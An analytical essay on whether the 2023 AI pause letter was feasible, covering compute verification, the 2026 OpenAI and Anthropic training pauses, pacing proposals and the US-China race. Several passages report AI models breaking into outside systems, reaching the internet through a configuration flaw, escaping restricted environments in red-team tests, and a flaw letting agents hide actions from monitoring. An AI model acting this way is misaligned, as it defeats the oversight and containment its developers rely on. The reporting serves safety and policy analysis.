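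Some evidence suggests that the letter changed public debate. The Future of Life Institute reported within days that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, had used it to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics. thezvi pointed to a Fox News report that Democrats and Republicans were uniting behind calls to regulate AI. West's debate was also a response to the letter.

It is harder to say how much of the change the letter caused. ChatGPT was four months old, GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier, and Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the statement on extinction followed in May. In the same week as the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed it, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. All of this pushed public debate in the same direction. The letter probably sped up a change already under way, and it gave people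 a specific proposal to argue about.

Its effect on American lawmakers seems to have been smaller. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported in September that Tegmark thought concern about AI was "finally" breaking through in Washington. He had just seen a bipartisan Senate briefing and a conference that featured Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Bannon, a right-wing media host. He wanted an AI equivalent of the American drug regulator. If lawmakers only began to take notice in 2026, the letter did little to persuade them in 2023.

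By then they also had to consider OpenAI's July break-ins, which Tegmark called a "canary in the coal mine" in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. The AI company employees who signed that month's letter asked only for "the option to buy time" if society needed it, which was less than FLI had asked for. President Trump, asked about the break-ins and calls for more regulation, said he didn't want to restrict the companies and come second to China.

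Tegmark, whose institute had appealed to the laboratories first in 2023, had also changed his mind about who should act. In an interview with Corriere della Sera, which Newsbomb's *«Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη είναι ήδη εκτός ελέγχου»* reported in Greek, he compared the situation to a Greek tragedy. He said that Musk, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, understood the danger but did not trust one another enough to stop. He concluded that the rest of the world had to step in.

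## Could a pause have been agreed, checked and ended?

People who said in 2023 that a pause would not work had different objections. Some thought the laboratories would never agree to one, some that nobody could tell whether they were complying, some that it would delay nothing, and some that it would never end. These objections don't fit together well. Companies could easily have agreed to a pause that delayed nothing, and a pause that nobody could enforce would probably not have become permanent.

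### Agreement

Few organisations could carry out the largest training runs, so Brian Armstrong's objection that so many parties would never agree does not apply to those runs. The blogger thezvi put the number at four at most. This is only one person's estimate, but it fits the fact that nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter.

Even four companies may fail to agree, since each loses by stopping alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

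Competition law was another obstacle. FLI's letter did not mention it, but it later led Amodei to ask for an antitrust waiver. Good motives may not satisfy a court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, rejecting its argument that such competition would lead to unsafe work. A six-month pause on a few training runs would have been a milder restraint and left every existing product on sale. A court might therefore have allowed it, but no laboratory tried, so nobody knows.

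The legal risk is much smaller when each company decides for itself, as Sam Altman pointed out in September 2026. But coordination was meant to let companies rely on each other, which they cannot do if they act separately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". FLI's voluntary pause may therefore have needed some help from government at the start. That brings it closer to what Tyler Cowen feared, although an assurance from antitrust officials is a much smaller intervention than a moratorium.

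### Checking

To check a pause, someone first has to define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI suggested using the amount of computation in a training run. For a large language model, this is roughly:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4. Outside researchers later estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but in March 2023 a rival that wanted to stay below GPT-4 could only have guessed how many operations that allowed.

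OpenAI could have made the letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", measurable by disclosing how much computation it used to train that model. Governments later set their own computation thresholds. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Biden's threshold would have been too high for FLI's purpose, because it would have allowed a training run about five times as large as GPT-4's.

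A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who took part in the 2023 debate that Ben West organised, cited an estimate from computer vision that the computation needed for a given result halves about every nine months. If language models improved at that rate, a training run just under the limit would, after six months, match one about 1.6 times as large that used the original methods. That is tolerable in a short pause. After three years, however, it would match one 16 times as large, so a long pause would need a limit that fell over time or a direct test of what models can do.

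Counting computation works best for pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed the ways developers can make a model more capable afterwards. They can use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, and they can give it tools, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's plug-ins. By 2026 reinforcement learning mattered so much that when the companies held their own pauses that summer, they mostly paused reinforcement learning.

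Outsiders could have learned only a little about a large training run. At 40 percent of their top speed, about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips would take three months to carry out 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Few organisations had that many chips, and Nvidia knew who its customers were. But the chips would have drawn only about 8 megawatts, which is not unusual for a data centre, and a company can use the same chips to answer users' questions, so knowing where the chips were would not have shown whether they were being used for training. David Manheim, who supported a moratorium in West's debate, conceded that nobody could yet monitor an immediate, temporary pause, much less enforce one.

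Manheim was right about formal monitoring, but informal checks might have worked fairly well for four companies over six months. A secret training run would have involved many employees, some of whom shared FLI's fears, and the company would have had to hide the resulting model for some time or explain where it came from. Such checks would probably have caught a company that ignored the pause, but not one that went slightly over the limit.

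The same problem came up in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began. The post gave one reason to believe the delay was real, though it amounted to only weak verification. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk under securities law.

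Amodei's September essay proposed a stronger kind of inspection. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing, employee-like access, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do it. thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December the companies were letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies that volunteered for inspection found it expensive and annoying, a reluctant company in 2023 would have been harder to inspect.

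### What a pause would have delayed

In April 2023 Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was still not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but that it was doing other work on GPT-4 that raised safety questions. This supports Scott Alexander's suspicion that a six-month pause might not have delayed anything, at least at OpenAI.

Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. A pause would therefore have forced Google to stop at least one large training run or keep it smaller. OpenAI would have given up little, while Google could have caught up with GPT-4 but not passed it. A Google executive might reasonably have objected to a limit set by the leading company's model.

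The size of any compute overhang depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the largest affordable training run grows fourfold each year, roughly as it did in those years. After a six-month pause, the first new run could be twice as large as the last one before the pause, and after a three-year pause it could be 64 times as large.

The first figure is not alarming, since the step up to GPT-4 had been about eightfold by the estimate in FLI's policy paper. The second is more worrying, because nobody would have studied the models in between, but it is probably too high, since companies have less reason to buy chips they may not use for training. A regulator could reduce the danger further by raising the limit in stages instead of removing it at once.

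Barnett feared that people would expect such a jump and keep extending the pause to avoid it, but after a six-month pause the jump would hardly have looked frightening.

### What would have allowed training to resume

Barnett argued that people would extend a temporary pause by default if developers had to prove their systems safe in a strict sense, a requirement close to FLI's. Nobody knew how to rule out that an AI was hiding its intentions, and he doubted that developers could meet such a standard in decades, let alone six months.

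He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. The estimate covers every route to a long halt, including a law written as a ban from the start and rules so strict that they amount to one, so it is not an estimate of what FLI's pause would have led to. He objected to an indefinite pause but was unsure whether a brief one would do more good than harm.

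Barnett sorted past moratoriums into those that people soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. The details of his examples complicate the sorting.

- **Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The conference at Asilomar followed in February 1975, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the scientists it funded. It later relaxed them.
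- **Gain-of-function research.** In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it had a process for reviewing such work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension.
- **German nuclear power.** After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium and took its oldest reactors out of service. By the end of June parliament had voted to give up nuclear power altogether, and the last reactors closed in April 2023.
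- **Nuclear tests.** The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961, and the treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere came only in 1963.

Germany is the best example for Barnett and Cowen, since its three-month nuclear moratorium did become permanent. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Chancellor Merkel's government had extended the life of the reactors only a few months before Fukushima. The moratorium suspended that extension. It gave a large, long-standing anti-nuclear movement the phase-out it had nearly won before, and AI faced no such movement in 2023.

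Barnett counted the gain-of-function pause among those that ended quickly, but it lasted more than three years. If a six-month AI pause had lasted that long, much of Cowen's warning would have proved right even though the pause wasn't permanent. The test moratorium supports a different worry, that a pause can fail because one party leaves, as this one did. The lasting ban came from a treaty that the parties negotiated afterwards.

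The biologists agreed on rules for their experiments without first showing that the experiments were safe. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger, with stricter laboratories for riskier work, and put off the most dangerous experiments. They could agree on these rules because they wanted to resume and understood the work well enough to rank its dangers. The AI laboratories of 2023 would also have wanted to resume after a pause, but nobody had an agreed way to rank the dangers of a model that did not exist yet.

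A few cases can show that some temporary pauses end and others become permanent, but not how often each happens. Of the three pauses in DNA research, virus research and nuclear power, one became permanent. If these were a random sample of similar pauses, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that become permanent would run from about 1 to 91 percent. The sample isn't random, because people remember cases that are famous or that suit their argument.

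Katja Grace (2026) argued in her 10 November post, *Live disagreements with people around me*, that a halt to AI development was unlikely to last extremely long. She compared people who worry that it would to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she wrote, people are not going to forget about it. She also thought it odd for people to accept huge losses now because they don't trust their future selves, or a future society, to decide sensibly.

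Grace presented this as a quickly written impression. The argument is convincing against a permanent halt, because the more valuable AI looks, the more companies and governments will want to start again. It is less convincing against a halt of ten or twenty years. Germany closed its nuclear reactors despite the electricity they produced, and Barnett noted that American nuclear capacity had been roughly flat since 1990 although no law forbade new plants.

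Barnett's own figures support Grace's case, because they suggest that a long ban would be very hard to maintain. He cited a finding that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a ban on making chips that raised the price elevenfold would lose its effect within about seven to ten years, and better methods would shorten that time. He thought governments would probably need a global police state to keep a ban working for decades. That difficulty is also a strong argument against trying for an indefinite ban.

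### The pauses of 2026

All of this was speculation in 2023, because no leading developer had paused. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused in 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Resumed after stronger security and monitoring |
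| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Started after smaller runs and tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Resumed most of it |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

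OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which its models also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company kept its largest run on hold for longer because it wanted to use smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, and to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quoted it. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had come at great cost and delayed its research.

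OpenAI did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but did not say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again.

OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company's admission that agents had found previously unknown flaws in its software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and resumed training. It said it had found no escape route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

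Those 11 days were more productive than critics of a short pause might have expected. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI did not need a stronger model to find these flaws, which supports thezvi's old point that testers could use a pause to catch up with existing models. The pause also supports Cowen, because the testing relied on agents that did not exist in 2023.

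None of the completed pauses became permanent. OpenAI's record suggests instead that a company which decides for itself when to resume might do so too soon. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, but the public learned of this only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

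Amodei said Anthropic's November delay was unusual because no incident had forced it. The company used the time to protect its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic plans to wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

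These were decisions by single firms, so they show little about whether rivals could agree. They also don't test Cowen's public choice argument, since no official had to approve the restart. They show that a leading developer can stop some of its most advanced training, survive commercially and start again, and that it may lose only a few weeks by doing so. Anthropic delayed after dropping its old pledge, so it was willing to pause on terms it chose but no longer willing to promise a pause that might make it lose the race.

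### From pausing to pacing

In 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* addressed feasibility more carefully than FLI had in 2023. It asked for tools that could slow automated AI research if that became necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop. It said the world today "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow that research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They agreed with the critics of 2023 that nobody had a reliable way to run a pause, but concluded that someone should build one.

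Amodei went further in his September essay, because he wanted companies to slow down now. He proposed starting with the embedded evaluators, then setting common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He did not set a capability limit or an end date. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

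He thought the 2023 pause had made little sense because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" Studying the models of that period for signs of dangerous behaviour, he wrote, was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is a good objection to a pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to a pause for practising cooperation. The companies could have used the models of 2023 to work out rules for inspection, and might then have had some of the tools whose absence the July signatories regretted.

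In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed specific waiting periods. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. The aim was to prevent AI from building its own successors with no human involvement, and to give researchers time to study each model first.

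A waiting period avoids several problems with FLI's pause, because its length is known in advance and nobody has to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". But someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research is exempt as safety work. Tech Trenches pointed out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. And because a regulator could extend the wait, it is again unclear what proof would end it.

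In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the proposal hopelessly weak. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wanted the car to stop, while Amodei offered to slow to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85.

Three years after FLI's letter, people were still treating a coordinated pause as if it were a unilateral one. Amodei still called a pause infeasible, and thezvi took him to mean a pause by America or Anthropic alone while China carried on. thezvi asked him to say whether he would want a pause that included everybody.

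Some of the free-market side's objections changed. In 2023 its writers had mostly argued that companies could not or should not slow down. With his "go ahead" in 2026, David Sacks conceded that the leading companies could slow down voluntarily. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) even argued for pacing on the ground that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

The distrust of regulators did not change. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reported his view that regulating the largest laboratories would let established firms write the rules and keep others out. Cowen and Andreessen had said much the same three years earlier, and Amodei's proposed regulator,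 which could stop training, gives them more reason to say it than FLI's voluntary pause did.

Other sceptics questioned whether a slowdown was needed at all. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarised arguments by the technologist Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI research has diminishing returns, so AI that helps with it will not improve itself explosively. METR, by contrast, guessed that AI had caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps 80 percent, though it relied on data that outsiders cannot see. A 14-day waiting period may be too short to matter if METR is right, whereas if Naam is right it guards against something that is not about to happen.

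## Would a pause have handed China an advantage?

Most of the free-market critics brought up China, but their claims differed. Bailey thought the Chinese government and Chinese developers were unlikely to agree to a moratorium, and that powerful AI was more likely to be safe if it came from American and European laboratories than from ones under an authoritarian regime. Daniel Castro went much further, telling James Pethokoukis for *No to the AI Pause* that "under no scenario is China going to stop", so countries that halted unilaterally would only put themselves at a disadvantage.

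Adam Thierer, Brent Orrell and Chris Meserole worried about cheating. In their R Street Institute essay, they recalled that the Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. It signed the treaty in 1972 and ran a huge secret programme, which President Yeltsin admitted twenty years later. The treaty provided for no inspections, so this is a good example of a state breaking a promise that nobody could check. But it hardly shows that cheating benefits the cheater, since the Soviet Union never used the weapons against the West, and an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 of its own citizens. A secretly trained AI model, however, would be useful for many things besides war, so the temptation to cheat would be greater.

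Pethokoukis quoted Eric Schmidt, who had written in Foreign Affairs that the first country to develop artificial general intelligence would have "a massive advantage" because it could use the system to build better ones and pull ahead in every other field of science. Schmidt compared this to America's brief nuclear superiority in the late 1940s. The comparison is less encouraging than he meant it to be, because in its four years as the only nuclear power, America did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

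Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution that the signatories had ignored America's "responsibility to stay ahead of potentially hostile foreign powers". His objection applies to any plan that narrows the American lead, even one that China accepts. The other critics mostly objected to a unilateral pause, which the letter had not proposed, or to one that China would secretly break.

### How much of the lead six months would cost

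Suppose the leader is L months ahead and stops for d months, while the follower carries on at a fraction r of its normal speed. When the pause ends,

remaining lead = L − r × d

For a six-month pause this gives:

| Lead before the pause | Lead afterwards if the follower keeps its full speed | Lead afterwards at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 9 months |
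| 7 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months | None: the follower is 2 months ahead | 1 month |

A coordinated pause on the letter's terms would have given almost the same numbers. A Chinese laboratory that obeyed it could, like Google, have kept training models up to GPT-4's level, so a follower 12 months behind would still have ended up 6 months behind. Only the last row would differ, because the follower could not have moved ahead.

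China therefore had a selfish reason to accept the pause, a reason Bailey and Castro did not consider. For the same reason, Cowen could have objected even if China kept its word.

The value of r is hard to estimate. Followers learn from the leader's published research and train their own models on the output of its products, so they progress more slowly when they run out of things to copy. A shortage of chips lowers r too. The formula gives the lead only on the day the pause ends. A pause would not have taken away any chips, so if America was ahead because it had more of them, it could have regained much of the lost time once training resumed. The loss would have been permanent only if China did something decisive while the gap was small, or learned things in those months that it would not have learned otherwise.

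### How far behind China was

In June 2023 Helen Toner (then on OpenAI's board), Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, who study Chinese AI, argued in Foreign Affairs that people overestimated China's AI capabilities. They put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones, and pointed to censorship, a shortage of advanced chips and a reliance on American research. They concluded that America could regulate AI without losing its lead.

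Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a shorter estimate in January 2026. It used an index that combines many test results into one score, and measured how long Chinese models took to reach scores that American models had already reached. Since 2023 the delay had averaged 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14. Toner and her colleagues had looked back from the Chinese models of early 2023 to the older American ones they resembled, whereas Epoch measured how quickly China later caught up. If the follower is speeding up, the first method will show a longer delay than the second.

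The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported in December 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. This gap can be mistaken for the one between China and America, because by 2025 most of the leading open models were Chinese and most of the leading closed ones American. In the spring of 2023, however, the best-known open model was Meta's Llama, so comparing it with GPT-4 would have measured the gap between two American companies.

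In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander estimated that America had ten times China's total computing power, and thought this hardware advantage was worth one to two years. That fits the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs, which increases fourfold a year and so takes about 20 months to grow tenfold. Chinese models trailed American ones by less than this on Epoch's tests, perhaps because methods spread quickly between the two countries. Alexander thought most advances soon leaked or were stolen, and saw no strong evidence that Chinese developers used their chips more efficiently.

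Release dates can also understate the lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. A Chinese company that matched the model on its release date would still have been seven months behind OpenAI.

If American labs had paused for six months in spring 2023, as FLI proposed, their lead would have narrowed, but China almost certainly would not have moved ahead. On these estimates, a two-year lead would have fallen to 18 months at worst, and Epoch's longest delay, 14 months, would have fallen to 8. No Chinese company released a model as strong as GPT-4 in the six months after the letter. In October 2023, Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, claimed to have matched it. With Epoch's average delay of seven months, a similar pause in later years would have left very little margin.

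### Chips and censors

The American government had already begun to slow China's AI development. In October 2022 it barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, which the government didn't ban until October 2023, so Chinese companies could still have bought chips nearly as good as those sold in America during a pause in mid-2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, later used about 2,000 of the weaker chips to train V3, the model that made it well known among researchers.

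Export controls affect the race more than a short pause would. Alexander cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to 10, and if the government allowed direct sales of advanced chips, it would fall to about 2. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a six-month delay would leave it half the size it would otherwise have been. The comparison is rough, because the projection covers chips and the delay affects what companies do with them, but the chip sales would plainly reduce America's lead more.

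Alexander complained that some of the people who warned most loudly about China also wanted to sell it chips. He named David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation and, according to Alexander, had played a major part in trying to dismantle the controls on chip exports. This inconsistency suggests that people who hold both positions may care less about the lead over China than they claim, though it doesn't refute their argument about China.

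By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence but nothing better, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department tried to stop them from renting better chips abroad. A new rule requires most companies to get a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts firms headquartered in America, as HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported. A government that feared losing its lead during a pause could tighten such controls at the same time.

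Chinese regulators were slowing their own companies too. On 11 April 2023, two weeks after the letter reached the press, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Companies would have to pass a security assessment before offering a product to the public. Its output would have to reflect "core socialist values". It would also have to be accurate, which no developer of language models could honestly promise. If a model produced forbidden content, the company would have three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence.

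The final rules, published in July, were milder. Companies had to work toward accuracy but did not have to guarantee it, and research on systems not offered to the public was exempt. The main Chinese chatbots opened to the general public only at the end of August. This delay is good evidence that the Chinese government would hold back AI products to protect its political control, but weak evidence that it would have agreed to FLI's pause. The rules did not limit the size of training runs, and the government relaxed them once companies objected.

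### Whether AI is a race at all

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander questioned the idea that anyone "wins" a technology. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but he did not make America dominant, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford were early carmakers, but Toyota matters as much today as their companies do. Alexander accepted that nuclear weapons were different, because a country either has them or doesn't. He thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where a rival two years behind has slightly worse planes.

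He made an exception for a fast takeoff, in which an AI improves itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes overwhelming. But everyone he knew who expected this also expected people to lose control of the AI, in which case it hardly matters whose laboratory built it. He accused his opponents of calling AI an ordinary technology when someone raised safety, but treating it as a contest for world power when someone proposed a delay.

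The accusation is fair to some of the critics. Castro dismissed fears of uncontrollable AI and then warned about falling behind China, though he may have been worried about ordinary commercial and military strength. It is less fair to Schmidt, who expected AI to help build better AI. That could happen gradually, over several years, and a country a year ahead might keep extending its lead while its systems stayed under control. Alexander said little about this middle case. He did acknowledge that AI "might tip the balance of a badly timed war", an exception that matters a lot to anyone who thinks a war over Taiwan is possible.

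Alexander also argued that a world with superintelligent AI would be so rich that its ruler would have no reason to oppress anyone, and that Xi Jinping was probably decent enough not to ruin it. Few readers who worry about China will find this reassuring. In a 2025 essay, Alexander wrote that people who take superintelligence seriously are naturally reluctant to let dictators have it. He had accepted the idea of a race for the sake of that essay, but the two statements are still hard to reconcile.

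Other defenders thought talk of a race helps create one. If American leaders keep saying they cannot slow down because of China, Chinese leaders have reason to conclude that they cannot slow down either. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepted that the competition was real but warned that if America raced as fast as possible and denied China chips, the outcomes could be far worse than the threat. The physicist Steve Hsu, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, reported "quiet confidence" in China, where national plans covered data centres, chips and electricity. He thought the American chip restrictions had only helped Chinese companies by pushing them to work together.

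The effect is plausible, but it would explain only part of China's interest in AI. China's government had already announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American products probably influenced Chinese companies more than American speeches did. ChatGPT showed them what a language model could do, and it would have stayed on the market during a pause.

### What Chinese progress did to these replies

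In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model and that anyone could download. That year *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected earlier statements by people worried about AI. One had written that China had "neither the resources nor any interest" in competing with America to build artificial general intelligence. Connor Leahy, who signed the letter, had said there was "no appreciable risk" from countries outside the West. The post asked how many people had supported a pause because they believed this.

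Leahy replied that only Americans had been stoking the race in 2023, and that others had since joined because the Americans "got what they asked for". His answer fits the events, but his original statement did not warn that the risk might soon change. Someone deciding on a long pause needed that warning, because r and L both change during the pause.

Another writer quoted in the post defended himself better. He had said only that a report to Congress gave no evidence that China was in the race, not that China was staying out of it. He also pointed out that DeepSeek's models, though impressive, had not advanced the state of the art. The post's claim that China had "obviously caught up" went too far, at least on Epoch's measure. But Chinese companies had come much closer than Toner, Xiao and Ding had led their readers to expect.

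Their argument was right about the six months after the letter but predicted the following two years badly. America's smaller lead makes a long unilateral pause much riskier than it looked in 2023, which strengthens the critics' case against one. It does not show that China would refuse a coordinated pause, as one reader of the post objected. A country that can compete may still prefer that everyone stop. America also has more reason to seek an agreement with a rival seven months behind than with one three years behind, because it can no longer count on slowing down alone.

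Alexander's argument has held up better. Chinese companies copied and caught up, much as he had said followers usually do, and no one gained lasting dominance from being first with a chatbot. His exception for a fast takeoff matters more now that AI does much of the work of building new models, though researchers disagree about how much this speeds up development.

### Whether China would have slowed down

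In 2023 there was little direct evidence about whether China would agree to a pause. Yi Zeng had signed the letter, but he did not speak for his government. China later joined two agreements on AI, neither of which limited training runs. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, it joined America and other countries in a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. A year later Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

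Richard Hanania, a political writer, asked in September 2026 why China was not already trying to slow AI research. Its government readily uses force against things it considers harmful, and he cited a video game trailer whose Chinese version blurred out smoking and dancing. Perhaps Chinese leaders thought the danger was small. Alexander had written in 2025 that, with a few exceptions, they did not really believe in superintelligence and planned to follow a year or two behind while using AI in factories, drones and robots. A government with that plan has less reason to fear the largest models, but would also give up less by agreeing to limit them.

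The two governments held their first dialogue on AI that same month, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit, which ended on 25 September, they agreed to continue it and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The stated purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both official statements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

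Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Shared tests could one day help both sides decide when to start or end a pause, but Bessent did not propose one. Ten days later he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. Thierer, Orrell and Meserole had made nearly the same argument in 2023.

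Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, which is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The two countries' disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

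At the summit of Pacific economies that day, Trump told the other leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Xi had called in July for international cooperation on AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), but he was asking countries to share it more widely, not to develop it more slowly. Open models and shared technology also help a country that is behind.

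The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two sides had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Nothing they had announced by late November limited training in either country. Castro may still be right that China would never stop. But the American government had not asked it to, and Trump had publicly ruled out the kind of agreement that would have tested the claim.

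## What would six months' delay have cost?

Many of the free-market critics thought a pause would do the most harm to people whom AI could have helped sooner. In their R Street Institute essay, Thierer, Orrell and Meserole gave examples from their work on the Chamber of Commerce commission. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, had told them about using AI to detect strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and about new treatments for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. Thierer, Orrell and Meserole also expected AI to make nuclear power plants more efficient, help control fusion reactors and lower the price of energy. They warned that a pause might delay these advances or prevent some of them.

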